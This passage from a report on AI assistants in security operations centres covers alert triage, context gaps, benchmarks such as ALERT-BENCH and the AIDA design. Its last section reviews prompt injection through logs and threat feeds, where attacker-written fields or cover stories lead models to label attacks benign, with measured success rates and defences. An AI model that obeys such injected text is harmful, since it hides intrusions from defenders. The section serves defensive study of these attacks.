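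For documents and old tickets, developers often use retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection for passages that resemble the alert and adds the closest matches to the model's input. These could include a backup policy or last month's ticket about the same server. But a passage can resemble the alert without applying to it. A ticket about nightly transfers from another department's laptop has nearly the same wording but doesn't show whether this alert is a real threat. The policy may also be out of date, and the old verdict may be wrong. Once retrieved, a dismissal that an analyst wrote in a hurry looks the same as one she checked with IT.

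Memory consists of notes that the assistant's software saves during one step or investigation and gives to the model in a later one. It can save the assistant from repeating work, but it can also preserve the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly decides at its second step that the laptop carries malware and saves this as fact, it may attribute everything it sees afterwards to the malware. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits this risk when reconstructing attacks from detailed records of programs, files and connections. The system saves only findings that the model has rated highly suspicious, and it keeps a separate memory for each case so that a mistake in one does not affect the others. *Memoir* (2026) found a similar risk in handling warnings from tools that scan program code for flaws. Stored explanations of past false alarms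 helped a model recognise new ones, but the system had to verify each explanation before using it, or it could excuse a real flaw.

#### Learning from past verdicts

An assistant can also draw general rules from many past decisions, and so capture some of what analysts never wrote down. Chen and colleagues tried this with four types of alert from a large company's SOC. For each type, a language model used 100 older alerts and the analysts' verdicts to write triage rules in plain language. It then revised the rules wherever their verdicts differed from the analysts'. The software accepted only rules that escalated every one of those alerts that the analysts had escalated. If no version did, people would continue to triage that type of alert themselves.

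For one type, which concerned Windows password data, agreement with the analysts' verdicts rose from 21.7% to 90.7% on the older alerts, with no threat missed. The researchers then applied the rules to 150 later alerts of each type. The rules still caught every alert the analysts had escalated in three types, but missed about a fifth of them in the fourth. Two of the four later sets contained only 5 and 19 escalated alerts, so a perfect score on either would be weak evidence that the rules are safe.

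The larger difficulty is that this test treats the analysts' everyday verdicts as correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these verdicts reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk. If the analysts had been dismissing real thefts as backups, the rules would repeat the mistake and still score well. Verdicts also go out of date. A server that justified escalation last year may be harmless now because the firewall blocks it. The researchers therefore rebuild the rules from recent verdicts instead of adding to the old rules, and propose regular checks on a sample of the alerts the assistant has closed.

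### What practitioners report about context

The interviews by Thurner and colleagues show how often these problems come up in practice. The participants, who had all used language models, were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three people who test defences by attacking them, and six managers or security chiefs. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, they listed possible uses on an online whiteboard, rated each for impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow for one use and then argued against their own design. The researchers noted whether each claim came from real use or from expectation. In their summary tables, they marked a problem as experienced if even one participant had met it, and the conference's reviewers objected that this can make a finding look better supported than it is.

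Many participants complained of generic answers. One said that a model on its own has no information about the network where an alarm occurred, which is needed to determine whether the alarm is false. A security engineer who had used a model to write detection rules found that it lacked information about the products involved and mixed things up. The same engineer described customers whose security products work poorly together, are badly configured or have never been used, and said that giving a model access to all of them is a significant challenge. Participants raised this access problem only for assistants built into a SOC's systems. An analyst using a chatbot avoids it by copying the data in herself.

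About half of the participants attributed unreliable output to inadequate context, and one blamed "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Almost all mentioned retrieval as a remedy, but only one reported using it. A security chief also suggested triaging alerts by comparing them with past ones, but none of the 25 participants had a system that did this. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners find context lacking, but they provide almost no evidence of what happens when a SOC supplies it.

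#### The nightly backups

The clearest example is the SOC manager's recollection of a model that kept flagging nightly backups because it lacked one fact, the backup schedule. Published output from another system contains the same kind of mistake. Zheng and colleagues examined attack reports from OCR-APT, an earlier tool that uses a language model to interpret suspicious activity on a machine. The tool had no record of what was normal on the machines it examined. Its reports described a routine script that backs up software packages as an attacker running hidden code, gaining higher privileges and securing lasting access. They also classified a standard memory-usage command as reconnaissance.

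A SOC could stop the false alarms by telling the assistant to ignore large transfers at night, but that would also hide theft. It would be safer to record that this laptop uses this program to send between three and five gigabytes to this server at around 02:00. The assistant could then dismiss the usual backup but still escalate a transfer of forty gigabytes, or one to a different server. A thief who copied a few gigabytes to an account with the same backup company might still go undetected.

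Canale found that this kind of precision can help with both errors. In the simulation, detectors that ignored the time of day raised alerts on nightly backups and still missed 12 of 14 attacks that copied unusual volumes of data between sites. Canale then compared how much data each account read from each table with the usual amount for that hour, and checked the volume of each copying job. These comparisons found 29 of 39 large-volume thefts, including the copying attacks, and added no false alarms. The result is probably optimistic, because Canale designed the comparisons after seeing which attacks the detectors had missed.

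A record of normal activity also has to come from a period without an intruder. Zheng and colleagues build theirs from data they assume is clean. In a real network, an intruder may already be sending files out every night when recording starts, and those transfers would then count as normal. The researchers also let analysts add confirmed false alarms to the record. This keeps it current, but an attack wrongly dismissed as a false alarm can make later attacks look normal.

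### The Cloudflare tunnels

The backup schedule is written down somewhere. In a harder case, from the university SOC, the analysts simply knew the deciding fact. Cloudflare, an internet services company, offers tunnels that let people reach a program on a private machine from the internet. A tunnel's address is four common words followed by a Cloudflare domain. Developers use tunnels to show others unfinished work, but attackers also use them to control infected machines. The text of one tunnel alert at the university named a group known for this.

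Of the 26 alerts that the Companion called uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned such tunnels. According to Banstola and colleagues, the analysts knew that students at the university run their own devices and often set up tunnels. The researchers conclude that the Companion lacked this background knowledge and that its reasoning was not at fault.

This is plausible, but it does not show that the analysts were right about all 15. The fact that most tunnels are harmless is weak evidence about any particular one. Even 15 harmless tunnels in a row would not prove much, because the chance of seeing that would be about 21% if one tunnel in ten belonged to an attacker. The analysts had presumably seen many more tunnels, which makes their confidence more reasonable, but nobody reinvestigated the tickets. "Uncertain" was a defensible answer given the evidence available to the Companion.

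#### Would writing it down help?

If the SOC had added to the Companion's instructions that tunnel alerts are normal at this university, the Companion would probably have called all 15 alerts benign, and the analysts would have had less to correct. But the change would also help an attacker who controlled a university machine through a tunnel, because the Companion would give the same verdict to tunnels from a student's laptop and from the payroll server, although only the first is ordinary.

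Analysts write rules this broad when they are trying to be helpful. On another ticket, an analyst told the Companion that everything under the university's domain was "not malicious". That rule would also apply to any university machine that an intruder had taken over. At the NCSA, it could have covered the hijacked database server. The analysts' knowledge about tunnels also varied. One asked the Companion to change a report to recommend blocking the tunnel service.

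The blind spot exists even if the knowledge is left unwritten. If analysts close every tunnel alert from habit, an attacker can already exploit that habit, and nobody can inspect or test it. Writing the assumption down as a rule lets people inspect and test it, but the rule then applies every time, even when an analyst might have noticed something odd about a particular tunnel.

A better rule would state when the knowledge applies. It might say that students often run tunnels on their own devices, and that the assistant may treat a tunnel as probably harmless if the register confirms that the device belongs to a student and the device has no other recent alerts. It might also tell the assistant to escalate tunnels from servers and staff computers. Because the rule depends on the device lookup, alerts from machines the assistant cannot identify should go to an analyst. The rule also needs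 an owner and a review date, since the university may change its policy on tunnels. The assistant could still miss an attacker using a student's laptop, and periodically checking closed tunnel alerts would be the main way to discover this.

The rules need protection. Banstola and colleagues did not publish the Companion's instructions because the instructions reveal which sources the SOC checks for each type of alert and when it stops looking. An attacker could use this information to choose the activity least likely to attract attention.

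### Missing context or a weak model

If practitioners are right that most failures come from missing context, a SOC should put more effort into registers and connections than into choosing a model. Thurner and colleagues caution that their participants are experts in security operations, not language models, and may have misjudged the cause of some failures. One analyst disagreed with the majority, comparing a model to something that puts a puzzle together well but does not know what the picture is meant to show.

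An experiment can separate the two causes by changing the context and the model one at a time. Canale did this in a simulation with 73 attacks. Earlier stages of the software detected 39 of them, and a language model then triaged the alerts. With tables that linked devices, accounts and services, a small Gemini model kept 30% of the 73 attacks in the analysts' queue. Without the tables it kept 21%, with the same number of false alarms. With the tables and the larger Gemini 4, the figure was 37%. In this test, switching to the larger model helped about as much as adding the tables.

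Neither improvement came close to solving the problem. Even with the tables available, the small model dismissed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had found, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. Letting a model run its own searches raised the share of attacks kept from 30% to 47%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Extra context can evidently lead a model to flag more harmless activity as well as more attacks.

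The largest gain came from changing what the model received. In one simulated run, Gemini 4 left 37% of attacks in the queue when earlier software combined signals for each person or machine separately. It left 67% when that software also used better-tuned rules and passed suspicion along the links between people, machines and services. False alarms stayed the same. Part of this gain came from detecting more attacks before the model received anything, rather than from giving it better context. The simulation is also easier than a real SOC, since every system keeps complete logs and the registers are correct unless the experimenter removes them.

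Zheng and colleagues found a similar result when they compared their system with OCR-APT on recorded attacks from a research exercise. With the same model, their system recovered 14 of 16 known traces of an attack, while OCR-APT recovered 7. Their system also selects evidence differently, but they report that the records of normal activity contributed most to its results. Knowing what was normal helped the model much less with ordering the traces than with finding them, and the system assigned only 6 of the 16 to the correct stage of the attack.

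Models also differ when they work from the same material. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several on 35 alerts, five of them from real attacks. GPT-5 judged 34 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 31. Each missed one attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also misjudged three false alarms, a modest gap between two strong models from 2025. The paper reports a consistent gap between such models and less capable ones.

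Some errors are not caused by missing facts. The Companion made its mistake about password-stealing malware even though its own draft contained the fact that should have prevented it. Tsegai and colleagues also warn that access to tools does not by itself make an investigation reliable. The evidence suggests that missing context causes many failures, but that a substantial number remain when it is supplied. This is a weaker claim than the one practitioners made.

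A SOC can run the same comparison on tickets that its assistant got wrong. For each ticket, the team adds the fact that the analyst relied on and repeats the investigation several times, since the answers may vary. If the verdicts become correct, the team has found a gap in its data. If they stay wrong, that kind of alert needs a better model or a human analyst. The team should also add the same fact to tickets from real attacks, because a fact that corrects a false alarm may also lead the assistant to dismiss an attack.

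## When there is enough evidence to close an alert

An analyst can keep investigating almost any alert, because there is nearly always another log to search. At some point she has to decide that she has enough evidence. How much she needs depends on the consequences of being wrong, which differ between closing an alert and escalating it.

### Why dismissal needs stronger support

A person can correct an assistant's mistake when it escalates an alert, but may never see an alert it closes. A missed attack also usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check. If these claims hold, an assistant should need better evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

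A team can sometimes recover from wrongly dismissing an alert. An intruder who stays in the network may set off more alerts, and each gives the team another chance to detect the intrusion. If an intrusion raises three alerts and an assistant misses 40% of attack alerts at random, it will miss all three only about 6% of the time. But misses are unlikely to be random, since an assistant that misreads one alert will probably misread similar ones. The team can also catch some mistakes by auditing its closed alerts.

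Escalating an alert helps only if the analyst's review adds something. It often does, because analysts have local knowledge that the assistant lacks. Banstola and colleagues left the final decision to analysts for this reason.

The difference in cost can be put as a rule. Let p be the probability that an alert belongs to an attack, c the cost of an analyst's check and L the loss if the team misses the attack. Escalating is worthwhile when pL > c, so the assistant should close the alert only if

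p < c/L.

If a check takes 15 minutes and a missed attack causes 1,000 hours of work, the assistant should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is below 1 in 4,000. If a missed attack causes 10 hours of work, the threshold is 1 in 40.

The main objection is that a standard this strict would overwhelm analysts. At 15 minutes each, checking 50,000 alerts a day would take 12,500 hours, or more than 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. *CORTEX* cites research by AlAhmadi and colleagues that reports false-alarm rates close to 99%. The rule also treats c as fixed, although each extra escalation delays the ones behind it and tired analysts check less carefully.

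The objection rules out escalating every doubtful alert, but wrongly closing an alert is still worse than wrongly escalating one. An assistant can resolve doubt by searching further, which takes no analyst's time. So the higher standard for dismissal should mean that the assistant investigates more before closing an alert and escalates those that remain unclear.

### The 3CX warnings

In March 2023, many organisations dismissed genuine warnings about a phone and video-meeting app made by 3CX, a company with more than 600,000 customers. According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers got into 3CX through an employee who had installed a compromised copy of trading software. They then reached the systems 3CX used to build its app, and customers received malicious code in an ordinary release with a valid signature.

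On 22 March the security vendor SentinelOne began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX desktop app, based on the app's behaviour, and its product quarantined the installers. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a notice from the Irish government's cyber security centre, also dates the earliest antivirus detections to 22 March. Customers raised the warnings on 3CX's forum. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that the moderators appeared to blame a SentinelOne error and told customers to contact that company.

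Another vendor, CrowdStrike, publicly reported the attack on 29 March. 3CX's *security incident update* gives that day as the date a third party told the company of the attack, and does not mention the earlier warnings.

According to the security vendor Fortinet, many organisations took the alerts for false alarms and set exceptions, which tell a security product to ignore a program in future. An exception is worse than a single wrong dismissal because it also suppresses later alerts. "Many" is Fortinet's impression, and it is unclear how often an exception let the malicious code run.

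The innocent explanation was plausible because the app came from a known supplier and security products sometimes wrongly flag new releases. A search for what the app did next might also have found nothing. *3CX VoIP software compromise supply chain threats*, an analysis of the code by the security company Huntress, found that the code's last stage waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers.

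But neither the supplier's reputation nor an empty search explained why a phone app had set off behavioural detections. Sophos and ESET products also flagged the app, which made an error by SentinelOne alone less likely. A team could have kept the app in quarantine and the ticket open until somebody explained the detection, but that might have left a call centre without its phones for a week.

### ALERT-BENCH

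ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai et al., October 2026) is the most direct test of whether assistants gather enough evidence before closing an alert. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity from a public dataset, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. Each assistant received one alert at a time, chose its own searches and then dismissed or escalated the alert. The sample contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to the attack.

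The researchers compared five common ways of organising a model's work. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with the same search tools.

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct, the loop described earlier, can make up to five searches.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
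- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes questions that would test its verdict, answers them and then revises.

#### Three measures of triage

Three measures are needed to judge the results:

- The miss rate is the number of attack alerts the assistant dismisses, divided by all attack alerts.
- The share escalated is the number of alerts it passes to analysts, divided by all alerts.
- The share of dismissals that are correct is the number of harmless alerts it dismisses, divided by all the alerts it dismisses.

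Direct-Prompt had the lowest miss rate of the five. It escalated 135 alerts, 134 from the attack and one harmless. It dismissed the other 1,112, of which 1,021 were harmless and 91 came from the attack. This gives

miss rate = 91/225 = 40.4%

share escalated = 135/1,247 = 10.8%

share of dismissals that are correct = 1,021/1,112 = 91.8%.

About 92% of the dismissals were right, although the assistant missed 40% of the attack alerts. This is the base-rate problem again. Only 18% of the alerts were attacks, so dismissing every alert would have been right 82% of the time. If attacks were rarer and the assistant still missed 40% of them, an even larger share of its dismissals would be right.

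The scores and totals that Tsegai and colleagues report are enough to work out all three measures for each method.

| Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Miss rate | Share escalated | Dismissals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 10.8% | 91.8% |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 14.0% | 89.3% |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 9.9% | 89.7% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 8.5% | 89.3% |
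| CoVe | 158 | 70.2% | 10.9% | 85.8% |
| Dismissing everything | 225 | 100% | 0% | 82.0% |

Self-Consistency would look best if judged only by the analysts' workload, but it missed more than half of the attack alerts. CoVe did worst, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

The evidence was usually available, so most misses came from how the methods investigated and decided. Between them, the five methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts. A team that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed the other 26 (11.6%) and sent 27% of all alerts to analysts.

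### Three faults in the investigations

#### Reading an empty search as reassurance

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The other methods showed the same pattern. Direct-Prompt, for example, dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts came from investigations that found no records.

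A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if an attack would probably have left a record in the logs searched. For the finance laptop, an assistant might search the web logs for the server's name and find nothing because those logs store only IP addresses. The search would have found nothing whether the transfer was a backup or a theft.

Most empty searches in ALERT-BENCH appear to have been uninformative in this way. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attack alerts, so those dismissals were right 82% of the time. Dismissing every alert without searching would have been right as often.

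ReAct's extra searches often returned nothing, and its escalation rate fell from 86.5% with no empty search to 11.9% after two. The empty searches may not have caused all of the missed attacks, because some attacks may leave fewer traces and also be harder to recognise for other reasons. But on the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively.

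#### Reviewing its own verdict

Self-Refine changed its verdict on 95 alerts during review, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 correct verdicts into errors. CoVe corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132 errors.

Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while CoVe reversed correct findings and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record during the review and had only reinterpreted the records it already had. A team should therefore be wary of an assistant whose safeguard is to ask the same model "are you sure?".

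#### Stopping too early

The five methods made about as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation, with ratios from 0.86 to 1.25. But four of the five made fewer searches that returned records before a dismissal. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

Harmless events may leave less evidence, which could account for part of the difference. But none of the methods had a rule requiring a fuller investigation before closing an alert, and a model evidently does not apply such a rule unless it is given one.

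### How AIDA investigates

Tsegai and colleagues designed the system AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work into four roles, three performed by a language model and one by ordinary software.

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to look up and can request five searches in a round. Ordinary software called the Executor runs them. It records whether each search returned records, ran correctly but found nothing, or failed.
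2. The Strategist commits itself to a verdict. It has to cite the records that support the verdict and give a confidence level.
3. The Adversary, a language model working in a separate context, receives the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are really in the records. It can object that the records contradict the verdict, or that some specific piece of evidence is missing.
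4. The Judge, also a separate language model context, weighs the verdict and the objection against the records. It either decides or names the missing evidence and sends the case back, for at most three rounds.

Every search result, verdict, objection and decision goes into a log called the Investigation Ledger. The system can add entries but cannot overwrite them, so an analyst can later see how a verdict changed and which records were available at the time.

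The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation for the activity or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap unless it helps establish a harmless explanation.

For the finance laptop, a positive explanation could be a record showing that the IT department installed the backup program, along with a record showing that the server belongs to the backup supplier. Finding no malware would not be enough by itself.

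#### A worked example

One test alert concerned a successful login to a mail server from inside the network. The Strategist found seven logins by the same user within three minutes and concluded, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack using a stolen account. Its stated reason was that the logins were too close together for a person to have typed them.

The Adversary objected that the records contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. It added that a mail program that keeps reconnecting produces the same pattern. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert, which was in fact harmless.

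The verdict was right, but the case shows a weakness in the standard. Nobody had confirmed that the user's mail program was reconnecting. The Judge relied on the absence of suspicious records and considered the search complete enough. An intruder who already controlled the user's computer and had her password could have left the same records. How well AIDA avoids false reassurance therefore depends on how complete a search must be before the Judge accepts it.

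#### Results

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and 99.3% of its dismissals were correct. It searched more before dismissing an alert (4.79 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.27).

The larger share of escalations is less of a burden than it looks. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so even an assistant that made no mistakes would have escalated that share.

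False alarms would matter more in a real queue. AIDA escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts and Direct-Prompt 0.1%. If a team received 50,000 alerts a day, five of them from attacks, AIDA would raise about 590 false alarms a day at that rate and Direct-Prompt about 50. AIDA would also catch roughly two more attack alerts. At 15 minutes a check, the extra false alarms would take 135 hours a day to review, or about 70 hours for each additional attack alert caught. That time would cost little compared with a serious breach, but the team would need about 17 more analysts. These estimates are rough because AIDA's rate is based on 12 false alarms and Direct-Prompt's on only one.

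### Which parts of AIDA helped

Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time and ran each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. Their scores correspond to these counts.

| Version | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
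| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens, which are the word fragments that a model processes and which largely determine the cost. Only the difference between the full system and the version without a Judge was large enough to rule out chance. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not establish a benefit from the Adversary.

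The full test of 1,247 alerts supports the same conclusion. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. Without the Judge, AIDA would have missed the same seven attack alerts and escalated 20.9% of all alerts instead of 18.4%.

The review stages therefore reduced false alarms, and the low miss rate must have come from the Strategist. A likely reason is its instructions to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try different search terms or time windows when a search finds nothing. The instructions also include a warning that for scanning activity, the alert itself may contain the only evidence. None of the versions in the experiment removed these instructions, so nobody knows how much Direct-Prompt would have improved with the same advice. A team could test this with little effort before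 building a system with several roles.

The experiment also left the Judge's ability to request more evidence almost untested. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never sent a case back. With Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, it did, and the extra rounds corrected 18 verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong.

With GPT-4.1, AIDA takes 12.7 seconds and costs about $0.11 per alert, so triaging 50,000 alerts a day would cost around $5,500. The cheapest of the five other methods would cost about $800. A team could also run AIDA on a model it hosts itself, but accuracy depends heavily on the model. On the 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, with four missed attack alerts and one false alarm. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, missed more than 90% of the attack alerts.

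### An easier queue than a real one

Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH and no harmless ones. A playbook that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed all others would have beaten AIDA without searching any logs, missing 2.2% of the attack alerts and raising no false alarms.

The assistants did not have this information about the rules, so their task was harder than the playbook's. But triage is usually hard because the same rule fires on both attacks and ordinary work, and this sample contains few such cases. A rule for encrypted connections fired on 3 attack alerts and 273 harmless ones. Only five alerts came from attacks other than web scanning. They covered two attack types, and AIDA missed four of the five, including alerts of both types.

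Many teams would also not escalate attack alerts like these one by one. The 220 web alerts come from an intruder searching for hidden directories and weak points in WordPress, the website software. At the NCSA, Yang and colleagues classed at least 27% of alerts as failed attack attempts, which would be about 6,500 alerts even on the team's quietest days. Failed scans are common, and a team mostly needs to find the few that succeed, which ALERT-BENCH does not measure.

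All five comparison methods ran on a single scenario, once per alert. The researchers tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have given it an advantage. They then ran AIDA on a second scenario from the same collection, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 24%.

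The one miss in that scenario came from a poor search. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, found nothing but the original alert, and dismissed the alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed because they saw the same incomplete records. Separate reviewers can catch bad reasoning, but they can't see a record that nobody retrieved.

GPT-4.1 was also about 18 months old when the results appeared, so newer models may well miss fewer attacks under all five methods. The three faults are still worth testing for, because a team can check for them in any assistant's logs.

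### What other benchmarks test

Several other tests have names that suggest they measure the same thing. Their tasks differ in ways that matter for closing an alert.

| Test | What the assistant receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | One alert and access to a SIEM | Find the evidence and dismiss or escalate |
| CORTEX | One alert and access to company tools | Follow the checks for that type of alert and decide whether it needs action |
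| SIABench | One alert and the network recording behind it | Examine the recording and judge the alert |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Tables of security logs | Answer questions about an intrusion |
| CyberSOCEval | Malware and threat-intelligence material | Interpret the material |

ExCyTIn-Bench is the closest to ALERT-BENCH in that it requires the assistant to search through logs. But it gives the assistant a preset question, so a high score would not show that the assistant knows when to stop investigating. CyberSOCEval tests knowledge that an investigator needs, but it does not include any alerts to close.

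On SIABench, the test from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* described earlier, GPT-5's only error was missing one of the five attacks. Its accuracy was therefore 97%, but it missed 20% of the attacks. The assistant also received the relevant recording, so it did not have to work out where to look.

*CORTEX*, written partly by employees of the security vendor Fluency Security, used investigations from working SOCs in more than ten scenarios, which makes its data more realistic than a replayed attack. Its system uses separate model roles to choose the checks, collect the evidence and write the verdict, and it escalates an alert if any check recommends escalation. For alerts that needed action, the F1 score rose from 0.66 with a single tool-using model to 0.78 with this system. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The reported false-positive rate fell from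 24.9% to 14.2%, but the median time per alert rose from 45 seconds to 152.

Those scores do not show how many attacks the system missed. *CORTEX* lists recall, the share of real cases caught, among its measures but reports no figure for it. The system also labels alerts with insufficient evidence "undetermined" and counts them as not needing action. A team that closed all of these alerts would be dismissing them because the investigation had failed to settle them. A stricter standard for dismissal should prevent that error.

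Very small demonstrations can provide even less evidence. Lazer and colleagues tested a triage prototype on six alerts. Fixed rules had a recall of 0.75, and an agent based on a language model had a recall of 1.0. With so few alerts, this means the rules caught three of four attacks and the agent caught all four, so one alert accounts for the whole improvement. To be 95% confident that an assistant's miss rate is below 5%, a team would need to see it handle about 60 attack alerts without missing any. The alerts should come from many separate intrusions, since 60 alerts from one scan would mostly test the same judgement repeatedly.

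## Reading evidence that an attacker may have written

Unlike most assistants, a SOC's assistant reads some text chosen by the person it is investigating. Anyone who sends a web request chooses the URL and the user-agent string. The sender of an email writes many of its headers, an intruder names the files they bring, and anyone at a login page can type anything as a username. Security products record all of this word for word because it is evidence.

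An outsider can put text into these records without having any access. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* points out that even a request the firewall blocks leaves its text in the log. Because failed attacks are so common, an assistant may read a lot of this text.

### Injection and ordinary deception

Prompt injection is text that someone places in data so that a model treats it as an instruction. It can work because the model receives its real instructions and the evidence in the same stream of text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) uses the term "log-substrate prompt injection" for the kind that arrives through logs. Injected text can also arrive through threat feeds, which are shared lists of suspicious addresses and files. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker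 could submit an entry whose description contains instructions. The text would stay in the feed until an assistant looked up that entry.

An attacker can deceive an assistant without giving it any instructions. For example, an intruder might name a program after the company's backup software, which might fool a human analyst too. Perfect separation of instructions from data would stop prompt injection, but it would not stop this kind of deception, because the false name is data and the model is right to read it that way.

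Canale tested both in the simulated company described earlier. Fixed, instruction-like text in fields that an attacker controls almost never worked. It caused the small Gemini model to close one attack case and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had another model write the attacker's text, see the verdict and try again. The text that succeeded gave a cover story, a plausible reason for the activity. Of the 27 cases that the small model had not already closed, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% of 24 cases after one attempt and no more within four. A real intruder seldom sees the verdict, so the first-attempt figures are probably more realistic.

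Some text is both a false claim and an instruction to the model about what to conclude, such as a note forged in the name of the SOC's own administrator.

### How often injected text works

Pandey and Bhujang's test from May 2026 covers the three outputs that matter most in triage, which are labels, summaries and recommendations. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, synthetic attack logs with text added to one field, and used 120 malicious logs for each combination of text, task and defence. With no defence, false claims of authority led the model to label 68% of the malicious logs benign. Text that imitated the log's layout led it to omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries and to advise against action in 39% of recommendations. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label, although a simulator the researchers had calibrated on older studies predicted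 that such orders would succeed 92% of the time. A team should therefore test the model it uses.

Newer models are also vulnerable. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B on 64 attacked cases per task. The models gave the wrong severity in 27% to 56% of the triage cases. The paper calls this "attack success", but it includes cases the models also got wrong without the injected text. If we count only cases where the model was right on clean evidence and wrong on poisoned evidence, the range is 19% to 25%. The models failed more often at triage than at summarising, the reverse of Pandey and Bhujang's result. The two tests score summaries differently, so they do not settle which task is riskier.

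Models vary most when they can run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that read cloud logs to repair faults, a different job from triage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the injected command in none of 160 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it in 86.2%. A model that scores zero on a fixed set of texts may still be vulnerable to others. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that in August 2026 the security start-up Tenet demonstrated an attack through logs on the coding assistant Claude Code that, by Tenet's own count, worked nine times out of ten.

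Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. One exception is a group known as TeamPCP, which used prompt injection against security scanners built on language models, though it is unclear how often that worked. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes the case in its summary of a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

### Five defences

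Pandey and Bhujang repeated their test with three simple defences. The table gives the share of malicious logs for which the injected text succeeded. It covers false claims of authority ("authority") and imitation of the log's layout ("layout"), the two kinds of text that worked best.

| Defence | Label: authority | Label: layout | Summary: authority | Summary: layout | Advice: authority | Advice: layout |
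|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Marking | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Marking and keyword removal | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Marking and fixed outputs | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

Differences of less than about nine percentage points could be chance.

#### Marking data as untrusted

The software puts each log field between markers and tells the model that the contents are data and never instructions. In the table, this marking cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%, but it did little for summaries. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that marking and training models to rank trusted instructions above other text both reduce the risk, but that neither isolates the model from what it reads. Marking also does nothing against cover stories, which led Canale's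 models to close attacks even though the models had been instructed to treat every field as untrusted.

Marking removes no evidence, so there is little reason to leave it out. Deciding which fields to mark is harder. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, divide cloud logs into fields that the cloud provider determines, such as the time, source address and account, and fields that the client supplies, such as file names and the browser string. They group events using only the provider's fields, so an intruder can't affect the grouping by choosing what to write. They also propose limiting the length of client-supplied text before a model reads it, but their prototype does not do this. The provider's fields can still mislead, since the recorded account may be stolen.

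The mark also has to stay with the text. If an assistant copies a browser string into a ticket or a saved note without the mark, whoever reads it during a later investigation may mistake it for a colleague's remark.

#### Cleaning fields

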